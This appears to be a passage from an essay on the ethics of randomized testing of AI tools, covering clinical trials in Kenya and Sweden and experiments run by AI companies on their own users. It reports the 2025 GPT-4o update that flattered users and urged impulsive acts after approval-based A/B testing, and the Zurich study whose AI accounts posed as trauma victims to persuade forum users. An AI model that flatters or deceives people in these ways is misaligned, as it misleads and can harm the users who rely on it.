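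The Institute of Medicine's meeting set a goal that by 2020 the best available evidence would support 90% of clinical decisions. Califf and colleagues see little progress towards it and find "stunningly few" arrangements for changing care in response to new findings. They blame electronic records designed for billing, managers' fear of exposing poor care, and unclear federal guidance on when a low-risk trial inside ordinary care counts as minimal risk. The admission is serious because two of them are among the framework's main developers.

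Failure to act on a trial's results can do more harm than the trial. Suppose the sepsis alert causes one extra death per 1,000 patients. During the three-month trial, 6,000 patients have clinicians who see the alert, and six die because of it. If managers take a year after the trial to switch the alert off for those clinicians, another 24 patients die. The trial is justified because it lets the hospital avoid such deaths, so a hospital with no plan to act on the results has no good reason to run it.

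The managers can reduce this risk by including a date for the final decision in their stopping rule. NYU makes the better version its new standard. Acting on results also affects consent. In 2014, as Applied Clinical Trials reported, Faden and colleagues argued that some randomized comparisons of accepted treatments could use streamlined consent "in a mature learning healthcare system with ethically robust oversight". A hospital that does not act on what it learns cannot use that argument to justify streamlined consent.

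### Justice between groups of patients

The framework itself addresses justice, contrary to critics who say that learning systems neglect it. It presumes against studies whose burdens fall mainly on disadvantaged patients. Under it, health systems should also seek out people whom research has neglected, such as pregnant women, whom researchers often leave out of drug studies for fear of harming the fetus. But others have given these questions less attention. *An Analysis of the Learning Health System in Its First Decade* found only eight papers that focused on ethics, most of them from the 2013 special issue that contained the framework.

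The average result of a randomized rollout can be correct and still hide an injustice. Suppose that 10,000 of the hospital's 12,000 patients have long medical records, and the other 2,000 are newcomers with very short records, many of them recent immigrants or homeless. The alert prevents three deaths per 1,000 patients in the first group but causes one per 1,000 among newcomers, because clinicians relax when no alert appears. Over three months, releasing the alert to everyone would prevent 30 deaths and cause two, so it looks like a clear success.

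The trial could not detect the harm to newcomers. If 2% of them normally die, detecting one extra death per 1,000 would take more than 300,000 newcomers in each arm. The hospital has to look for the problem in other ways, such as checking in shadow mode how often the model misses sepsis in patients with short records, and pooling its data with other hospitals. It can also tell clinicians not to rely on the model for these patients. The duty to address inequalities therefore includes running other tests when randomizing is not enough.

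### What carries over to an AI company

Part of the framework applies to a company that runs a chatbot for millions of people. The company controls the product and the records of its use, so it can learn about the product's effects in ways nobody else can. The group gave health systems a duty to learn for the same reason. Users also have rights, can lose privacy or money, and may belong to groups that the product serves badly.

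A company has no duty to give each user optimal care, so its duty to learn is weaker than a hospital's when the only question is how to make a decent product better. In the sepsis trial, a clinician who sees a patient doing badly must put that patient before the experiment. Nobody watches over a chatbot user in this way, so a company that randomizes its users should provide substitutes, such as an easy way to return to the old version and an independent person who can stop the test.

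Of the duties in a learning health system, the patient's duty to contribute applies least well to AI deployment. It depends on a shared institution that serves nearly everyone and uses what it learns to help the people it learned from. A chatbot's users come and go, the company may keep its findings from competitors, and the improved version may cost more than some users can pay. Publishing important safety results would give users a better reason to help, but their help would still be a favour to the company and the public. The company therefore cannot claim that fairness requires users to take part, and it needs either their agreement or a test so harmless that nobody could reasonably object.

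In an editorial, Califf and colleagues raise a similar problem within health care. Insurers, data brokers and makers of health apps now do much of the learning, although most never treat patients and they rarely open their analyses to public scrutiny. Califf and colleagues ask what ethics should govern these organisations but don't answer the question. A reasonable starting point is how far people depend on the organisation's judgment. Regardless of its terms of service, a company that invites people to describe their symptoms to its chatbot takes on more of a clinician's duties than one whose chatbot suggests recipes.

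The patient's duty would apply more fully in a national health service that offered its own chatbot to every resident. Such a service can pool its records more easily than competing American hospitals, and the people who provided the evidence would be entitled to use the improved version.

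## What randomized rollouts of clinical AI have found

Penda Health, a network of 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, hosted two randomized comparisons of the same AI tool in less than six months. Penda ran the first as quality improvement, and researchers mostly from outside Penda ran the second as a formal clinical trial.

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As the officer types up the visit, a program called AI Consult sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell signals advice, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

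*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the rollout that began in January 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports on the trial that began in April.

| | January rollout | April trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | January 30 to April 18 | April 22 to July 16 |
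| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Size of the comparison | 39,579 visits | 9,347 patients |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| What patients agreed to | Use of their data | Taking part in the trial |
| Tool in the control group | Ran unseen | Switched off |
| Main measure | Errors, judged from the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |

The published total of 39,849 visits for the January rollout is probably an error, since the two groups of 20,589 and 18,990 add up to 39,579. The April trial enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347 of them.

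### Fewer errors in the notes

In January, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. At first, between 35% and 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as in the control group, where the software ran in shadow mode. In March, managers began coaching the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of their visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%.

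OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to judge 5,666 of the visits from the written record. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that a tool was being studied. For visits from March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Errors were common, and the published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Before the coaching began, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily be chance. The main result therefore reflects the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

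OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped analyse the data and write the paper. The physicians didn't know which group each note came from, which guards against favouritism. But they judged what clinicians wrote down, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the rollout, a typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. If a clinician asks how long a child has had a fever but doesn't record the answer, a physician reading the note may count an error. If the tool reminds her to record it, the physician won't count that error, even though the child gets the same care.

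*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two Nigerian clinics whose design reduces this problem. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after seeing a language model's feedback. Physicians at the clinic, rather than remote reviewers reading the notes, then assessed the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

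Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no recorded answer. Patients' later behaviour may also be a misleading measure. Those who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

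### Treatment failures in the April trial

Agweyu and colleagues measured patient outcomes. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians classified the cases without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%), but the main analysis estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77).

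Coverage of the trial could give readers opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw figures, 2.2% and 2.0%. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a "23% decrease" in treatment failures. Both added that the difference was not statistically significant.

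The figures point in opposite directions because only the odds ratio adjusts for clinic and clinician. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups, which by chance were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool's group but only 9% of those in the control group. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied more of the tool's group, a raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

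| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 120 of 4,000 (3%) | 80 of 2,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 40 of 4,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 135 of 6,000 (2.25%) | 120 of 6,000 (2%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic but seems to cause failures when the clinics' results are combined. This is Simpson's paradox, as in the flu month example. The adjusted figure is the better estimate for the Penda trial, because it compares patients in similar circumstances and the imbalance arose by chance. The researchers could have avoided much of the confusion by drawing lots separately within each clinic, as Penda had done in January. Some imbalance would have remained, since Penda's clinicians move between clinics.

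The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large increase in failures is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not establish a benefit. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and it was too small to detect a modest benefit. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would have required about 16,200 patients per arm, based on the formula used for the scribe trial and the researchers' own assumption about how similar each clinician's patients are.

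The trial provides even less evidence about rare, serious harm. The reviewers attributed none of its 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalizations and six deaths) to the tool. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and those involved decided not to extend the trial.

### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

The notes improved in April too. In a review of 2,000 records, the odds that a treatment plan was appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. But the researchers found no significant change in how clinicians treated particular conditions. For instance, 42% of feverish patients in the tool's group received proper antibiotic treatment (which meant no antibiotics if none were needed), compared with 46% in the control group. The groups with each condition were small, so the study may have missed real changes. Still, the result fits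 the suspicion that the tool improves notes more than care.

Another explanation is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. In January, clinicians with the tool made one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. The best estimate from April is one fewer treatment failure in every 200 patients. If both figures are right, clinicians with the tool avoid about 14 errors for each treatment failure they prevent.

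Fourteen days may also be too short to capture some benefits. NPR describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. An early diagnosis like this could matter for the rest of the child's life without changing whether his treatment counts as a failure two weeks later.

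The April trial may also have understated the tool's effect because the researchers did not add incentives for clinicians to use it, and because clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts. Yet reviewers rated 92% of those alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

The trial also began only four days after the January rollout ended. Clinicians who had the tool in January had learned from it: the share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. Some of them probably joined the control group in April and kept their new habits. A deployer that wants to randomize twice should therefore record who has already used the tool and balance them between the groups.

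### What patients agreed to

Penda asks patients to sign a general consent form that allows it to use their de-identified data for research and to phone them afterwards. Patients had agreed to this in 78% of the 52,409 eligible visits during the January rollout. The ethics committee decided that no further consent was necessary because the research did not change the care patients would receive during the phased release. But their answer on the form affected only whether a visit was included in the analysis, and patients who did not agree still saw clinicians who had been randomly assigned to work with or without the tool.

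In April, research assistants told patients about the AI tool and asked for their written consent before the consultation. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (3%) declined. Patients who agreed did not learn which group they were in. Clinicians also had to consent, and 570 patients saw one who had not.

The ethics committee's reasoning in January was sound if Penda would have released the tool in stages anyway. That is plausible, since Penda had built the tool and already used an earlier version. Kenya's health ministry, Nairobi County and the ethics committee all reviewed and approved the project, even though it was labeled "quality improvement". Because of that label, nobody had to tell patients about the random assignment. The project would not have qualified for light review under NYU Langone's rule, because it tested whether a clinical tool works.

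The April trial shows that asking patients for consent was possible, but it required research assistants and meant covering far fewer patients than the January rollout. The trial also excluded people who were too impaired to consent or needed emergency care, some of whom might have benefited most from a second check. In the January rollout, a notice in each clinic and an easy way to object would have informed patients without excluding the sickest.

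### Whether equipoise survived the first result

The dates answer part of the objection to withholding the tool from half the clinicians in April, after the January rollout had shown that it reduced errors. PATH (2025), the global health organisation that sponsored the trial, announced it on March 11, while the January rollout was still running. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) made the January results public on July 22, six days after the trial stopped enrolling patients, so they could not have changed the minds of outside experts during enrolment.

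Some Penda staff worked on both studies, however, and may have known the results earlier. Binik and colleagues' test is whether informed experts would still have disagreed if they had seen the January results in April. They probably would have, because the rollout found better notes but only weak, inconclusive evidence about patients. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) describes the trial's aim as finding out whether the tool reduces return visits and emergency care, which the January rollout had not settled.

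The April trial gave experts less reason to fear that the tool makes treatment fail more often, but there is still no proof that it makes patients healthier. The tool costs about four cents per patient. A clinic network could reasonably adopt it for the better notes, or run a larger randomized trial to find out whether patients benefit.

### Warnings that nobody saw

Running the tool in shadow mode in January hid its warnings from clinicians, the same problem already described for the sepsis alert. Korom and colleagues reviewed 12 safety reports from the rollout, five of them from the control group. In three of those five, the software had produced red alerts that the clinician could not see. One report involved a missed check for anaemia, and another involved an unsafe prescription for a newborn. The third involved a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, who died. Several of the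 hidden alerts had called for a closer examination of that patient's heart and lungs.

A visible alert might not have saved this patient. An infant with low oxygen in the group that had the tool also died, after red alerts recommended giving oxygen. The clinician may never have seen the alerts, because they did not display reliably in the first month.

Penda had warnings about the control patients and could have shown them with almost no extra effort. One could argue that it still owed these patients nothing extra, since the alerts would not have existed without the rollout, but the reason for hiding them was doubt about whether they helped, as with the sepsis alert. The alerts were also far too frequent for each one to signal an emergency. If about 40% of the control visits ended with a red alert unresolved, there were roughly 7,500 such visits in 11 weeks, or nearly 100 a day. Someone reading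 the log on the day of the patient's visit would have had to pick out the chest pain from all the others.

Neither reason covered every alert, though, since a senior clinician can check a newborn's prescription against a dosing table in a minute. Before the rollout, Penda could have listed a few kinds of alert, such as dangerous prescriptions, low oxygen and signs of heart trouble, and had someone review them as they appeared and phone the clinic. This would have made the two groups slightly more alike and the measured effect slightly smaller, which is worth accepting to prevent a death. Penda did review cases quickly during the rollout, but only after a patient had come to harm.

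In April, the researchers switched the tool off for the control group. This meant there were no hidden warnings, but it did not make the control patients safer. It also meant that nobody could later compare what the tool would have flagged in the two groups. Switching the tool off is reasonable when a deployer has nobody to review the alerts, but the lack of a record of warnings does not by itself make it the more ethical choice.

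### Breast screening by lottery in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) in European screening programmes, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace one of the two readings for most women. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the software scored each image in the AI group from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every image, and the software analysed none. A computer randomly assigned the women to the two groups after their X-rays. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

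Women learned about the trial from their invitation letter and a text message, which linked to a website with details. They could opt out when they came for screening, and the Swedish Ethical Review Authority waived written consent. According to DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*, 172 of 106,106 women opted out. Some of the others may not have read the letter, so this doesn't show that nearly everyone approved. But each woman got advance notice and had an easy way to refuse, which is more than the patients in Penda's January rollout had.

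The researchers also set a safety condition. After 80,000 women had joined, the trial could continue only if screening with AI was finding more than three cancers per 1,000 women. It was finding 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group, and it needed 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers does not prove that women benefit, because some cancers would never have caused trouble. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings because radiologists missed them or they were not yet visible at the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without, with a confidence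 interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and the upper limit of 18% just met that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although some coverage suggested it did. The ASCO Post wrote in a headline that AI "lowers" the rate, and ecancer reported a 12% reduction in later diagnoses.

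Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. But that share can also rise when screening finds more harmless cancers, so it is weaker evidence of benefit than a fall in interval cancers would have been. The result is still useful for a hospital with too few radiologists, because AI can cut the reading work by almost half without a large increase in missed cancers.

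### Breast screening by choice in Germany

The German PRAIM study covered more women, with 461,818 in the analysis, but did not randomize them. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that radiologists at 12 sites decided for each examination whether to use software that displayed an AI's findings. If at least one of a woman's two radiologists used it, the study counted her in the AI group.

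| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled for more tests, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for both the AI's classification of the images and the pair of radiologists. The first adjustment was necessary because radiologists tended to use the software for easier images. The AI classed 59% of the images in the AI group as normal, compared with 53% in the control group. The second was necessary because pairs of radiologists differ in how readily they recall women. Together, the adjustments more than doubled the difference in cancers found and turned an increase in recalls into a small decrease.

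The adjusted and raw results also pointed in opposite directions at Penda, but adjustment is harder in Germany. At Penda the imbalance came from random assignment, so any difference that the analysis missed was also due to chance, and the confidence interval allows for that. In Germany it came from the radiologists' decisions. A radiologist may have turned to the AI when she was tired, or when something about an image bothered her, and no adjustment can correct for reasons that nobody recorded. The researchers checked for such bias by running their analysis on a made-up intervention that could have no effect. It showed a difference of 0.8% in cancers found, with an interval from about −10% to +12%. This is reassuring, but the real AI's estimated benefit of 17.6% could still be biased by several percent.

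PRAIM, the German study, was broader than MASAI, the randomized Swedish trial. PRAIM involved 119 radiologists and used X-ray machines from five manufacturers. In MASAI, 16 radiologists at a single unit read all the images, which came from one manufacturer's machines. Because MASAI was randomized, it gives better evidence that the AI caused the improvement, but PRAIM better shows that the improvement can happen in many ordinary clinics. The two programmes used AI differently, so neither result exactly confirms the other, but both found more cancers with AI.

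In Germany, the AI also analysed the control group's images, and it found 3,140 suspicious enough to trigger an alert that the radiologists did not see. In the AI group, 3,959 such triggers led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had first judged the image unsuspicious. At the same rate, the hidden alerts would have led to about 160 more diagnoses, though this estimate is rough because the groups differed. A programme that runs AI on its control group should plan to have someone review the hidden alerts a few weeks later. Breast cancer usually grows slowly enough to allow that delay, and the review would not disturb the comparison of the original readings.

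### People who consult a chatbot themselves

Members of the public usually can't judge an AI's medical advice for themselves, as Penda's clinicians and the radiologists could, and a randomized experiment suggests that this matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Each person was randomly assigned to use either one of three language models or any other source they chose.

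When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They were no better than the control group at this or at deciding what to do, such as whether to seek urgent care. A company that tested only the models would have expected a large benefit that the experiment did not find.

The participants in this experiment were not ill, so it measured how well they interpreted a written case, not their health outcomes. It also used models from 2024, including GPT-4o. Newer models may be better at asking for details that a worried person leaves out, but a high score on a medical exam would not show whether they are. An experiment with invented cases is a sensible step before a rollout because nobody gets hurt if the advice is bad.

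### Alerts and stroke tools without a control group

Most hospitals that evaluate an AI tool compare patients from before and after they introduced it. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports a 2026 study of this kind. Eleven New Jersey hospitals introduced software that recalculates each patient's risk of deterioration every 15 minutes and alerts an emergency team when it is high. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

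The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for the patients' risk, so part of the raw fall probably reflected healthier patients. The rest may be a real benefit, and the emergency teams did respond more often, in 37.5% of hospital stays compared with 25.3% before. But the hospitals also trained their staff and changed how the teams worked. The researchers credit the software, training and team changes together, and one of them said that the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm". A hospital that bought the software without the training could not count on the same result.

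The health system had tried the software at one hospital before introducing it at the other ten. If it had randomized the order in which those ten started, it could have compared hospitals with and without the alerts in the same months. To separate the software's effect from that of the training, it would also have had to give some hospitals only the training.

A study can also find no effect without showing that there is none. *AI Tools Show Limited Impact on Stroke Outcomes at Already-Optimized Centers* (Mann, 2026) describes a study that compared 205 patients treated at a New York stroke centre in 2014–2018 with 671 treated there in 2021–2024, after the centre had introduced several AI tools. Treatment times and where patients went after leaving hospital did not differ significantly. Maria Sanmartin, who led the study, warned against reading this as evidence that the tools don't work,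 since the centre was already very efficient.

Her caution is right, and the small numbers also justify it. If half of stroke patients normally went straight home, a comparison of this size could reliably detect only a change of about 11 percentage points or more. The two groups were also several years apart, and other parts of stroke care may have improved or worsened in that time. The study gives the centre a reason to doubt that the tools transformed its results, but it is not enough for another hospital to decide whether to buy them.

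### How few tools get a trial

Lång and colleagues searched for studies of AI in mammography from 2015 to 2020 and found no prospective trials. Trials have become more common since then, but they remain rare for language models. The University of Birmingham describes Penda's April trial as one of the first anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. The share given earlier, under 2% of published studies of language models in clinical use, probably overstates how often these tools are tested in trials, because it leaves out tools in use that have no published study.

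Vendors can often sell a tool without such a trial. Sanmartin points out that the American clearance documents for the stroke tools describe them as triage aids and do not say that they improve patients' outcomes. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that Penda's tool was outside its remit.

Trial length is another obstacle when patients' outcomes appear slowly. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, nearly five years later. Penda carried out two comparisons in under six months, in clinics that mostly serve people on low and middle incomes. It could assign the tool through its records software and follow patients by phone. Finding enough patients to measure rare harms was much harder, and a network of 16 clinics is unlikely to manage it alone. Several networks that plan to release similar tools could randomize in the same way, measure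 the same outcomes and pool their results.

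## AI companies' experiments on their own users

An internet company can run an experiment on its users in a week without telling anyone, while a clinic network needs months and a team of researchers to compare patients with and without an AI tool. From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread between friends online. The news feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts, chosen by an algorithm. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed two parallel experiments with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University. In one, the software hid some posts containing positive words, and in the other, it hid some containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. In the control groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random.

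The researchers then counted the emotional words in what users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000, and people who saw fewer negative posts used about 0.7 fewer negative words. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what psychologists call a small effect. The researchers argued that even tiny effects matter on a network of Facebook's size. Word counts are a poor measure of mood, because someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The experiment therefore could not show that anyone felt worse.

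The results appeared in PNAS in June 2014 and caused an outcry. The researchers had written that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's data use policy. Cornell's ethics board had not reviewed the study as Cornell research, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Verma, the journal's editor, acknowledged in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the Common Rule did not bind a private company, but was concerned that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Facebook apologised and promised to revise its internal review, according to Nautilus.

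Meyer defends the experiment by arguing that the news feed itself had never been tested. Facebook had changed how people express themselves, with unknown effects on their mental health, and few people had objected. Some academic studies of the feed suggested that friends' cheerful posts made users feel worse about their own lives, others that gloomy posts depressed them, and others that neither mattered. Hiding cheerful posts might therefore have helped users or harmed them, and only Facebook could run an experiment large enough to find out.

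This justifies running an experiment, but not the way Facebook ran it. The published paper gives only one selection criterion, viewing Facebook in English, so teenagers and people with depression may have been included. Meyer herself, writing with other ethicists, thought the researchers should have sought an ethics review and told the users afterwards. Neither step would have spoiled the result, since the review would have come before the experiment and the disclosure after it.

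### A chatbot update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

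OpenAI had run an A/B test first. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company gave the model to a small number of users and measured how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two answers they preferred when they saw both, and how they used the product. The results were good. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on interviews with employees, that OpenAI had tested several candidates and that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day.

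The test, like part of the training, treated users' approval as a sign of a good answer, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra signal of which answers the model should learn to give. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. A user who announces a reckless plan to leave his job may well click thumbs up if the chatbot calls him brave, and the test would count that as a success.

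Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. If so, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. The company's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against good figures and released the model because users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

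The A/B test had correctly shown that users preferred the new version. It was a mistake to treat this as evidence that the new version was good for them, because a randomized comparison fairly tests only the outcomes it measures.

OpenAI could have measured flattery with little effort. Suppose the old version endorses a bad plan in 10% of the conversations where a user proposes one, and the new version does so in 15%. By the formula used for the scribe trial, reviewers would need to read about 680 such conversations from each version, without knowing which was which, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading conversations raises privacy problems, so the company should ask those users for permission first or have software classify the conversations. Thinking to measure flattery is harder, but the expert testers' unease could have prompted OpenAI to do it.

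The result of an A/B test also depends on which version the company compares the new one with. OpenAI replaced HH with the version from March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If each version is slightly more flattering than the one before, comparisons between successive versions may never show a large change. A company can guard against this by also comparing each new version with one from a year earlier.

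OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early. Its promise to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction is less reassuring, because people can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that flatters them.

### Studying wellbeing and persuasion

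Two other experiments measured effects on people that ordinary product tests leave out. One was a trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the other in secret, and moderators of the discussion site Reddit made it public in April 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

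| | MIT and OpenAI | University of Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 981 recruited adults | Users of a Reddit debating forum |
| Length | 28 days | Four months |
| Did they know? | Yes | No |
| What the researchers did | Assigned a type of chatbot and a type of conversation | Posted 1,783 AI-written comments as if from people |
| Main outcomes | Loneliness, time with other people, dependence on the chatbot, problematic use | Whether users said their view had changed |
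| Publication | March 2025 | Abandoned after complaints |

Participants in the MIT trial agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). An ethics board approved the trial, and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

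Participants who used either voice version of the chatbot ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those who used text, after adjustment for time spent. That adjustment weakens the comparison because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. At six minutes a day, for example, the adjusted analysis compares typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen users of text, and those groups were not formed by chance.

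The trial's most widely noticed finding was that the heaviest users ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers had not randomized the amount of use, so some people may have used the chatbot more because they were already having a bad month. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also could not show whether people would have been better off without it. A company could learn more about heavy use by randomizing a product feature. For example, ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI could show the suggestion to a random half of a group of volunteers and ask everyone about loneliness a month later.

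OpenAI published these results even though they did not make its product look good. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary OpenAI wrote with MIT, also warns that strong emotional use is concentrated among a few people and may not show up in averages across all users. The summary came out five weeks before the GPT-4o update, yet OpenAI later admitted that its research on emotional reliance had not become part of its pre-release checks. The company had a better set of outcomes available but did not use it to decide what to release.

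The Zurich researchers ran their study on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments but argued that the subject's importance justified this and that telling users would have made the study impossible. iAfrica reports that the researchers' instructions to the AI models falsely claimed the users had given informed consent.

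According to a draft of the results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. But unlike an honest human commenter, the AI could invent whatever life story suited the argument, so this figure doesn't show that AI argues better than people.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that Reddit's chief lawyer had threatened legal action. Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was concerned about signs that the researchers had profiled some users.

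Meyer's argument about untested releases does not justify the Zurich team's experiment, because nobody may fill a forum with chatbots that pretend to be rape victims. The researchers also had other ways to study persuasion. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the same forum without posting there, and the moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first. Offline tests are less realistic, but the team could have had volunteers debate a mixture of people and chatbots after telling them that some opponents might be AI.

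### Testing for engagement

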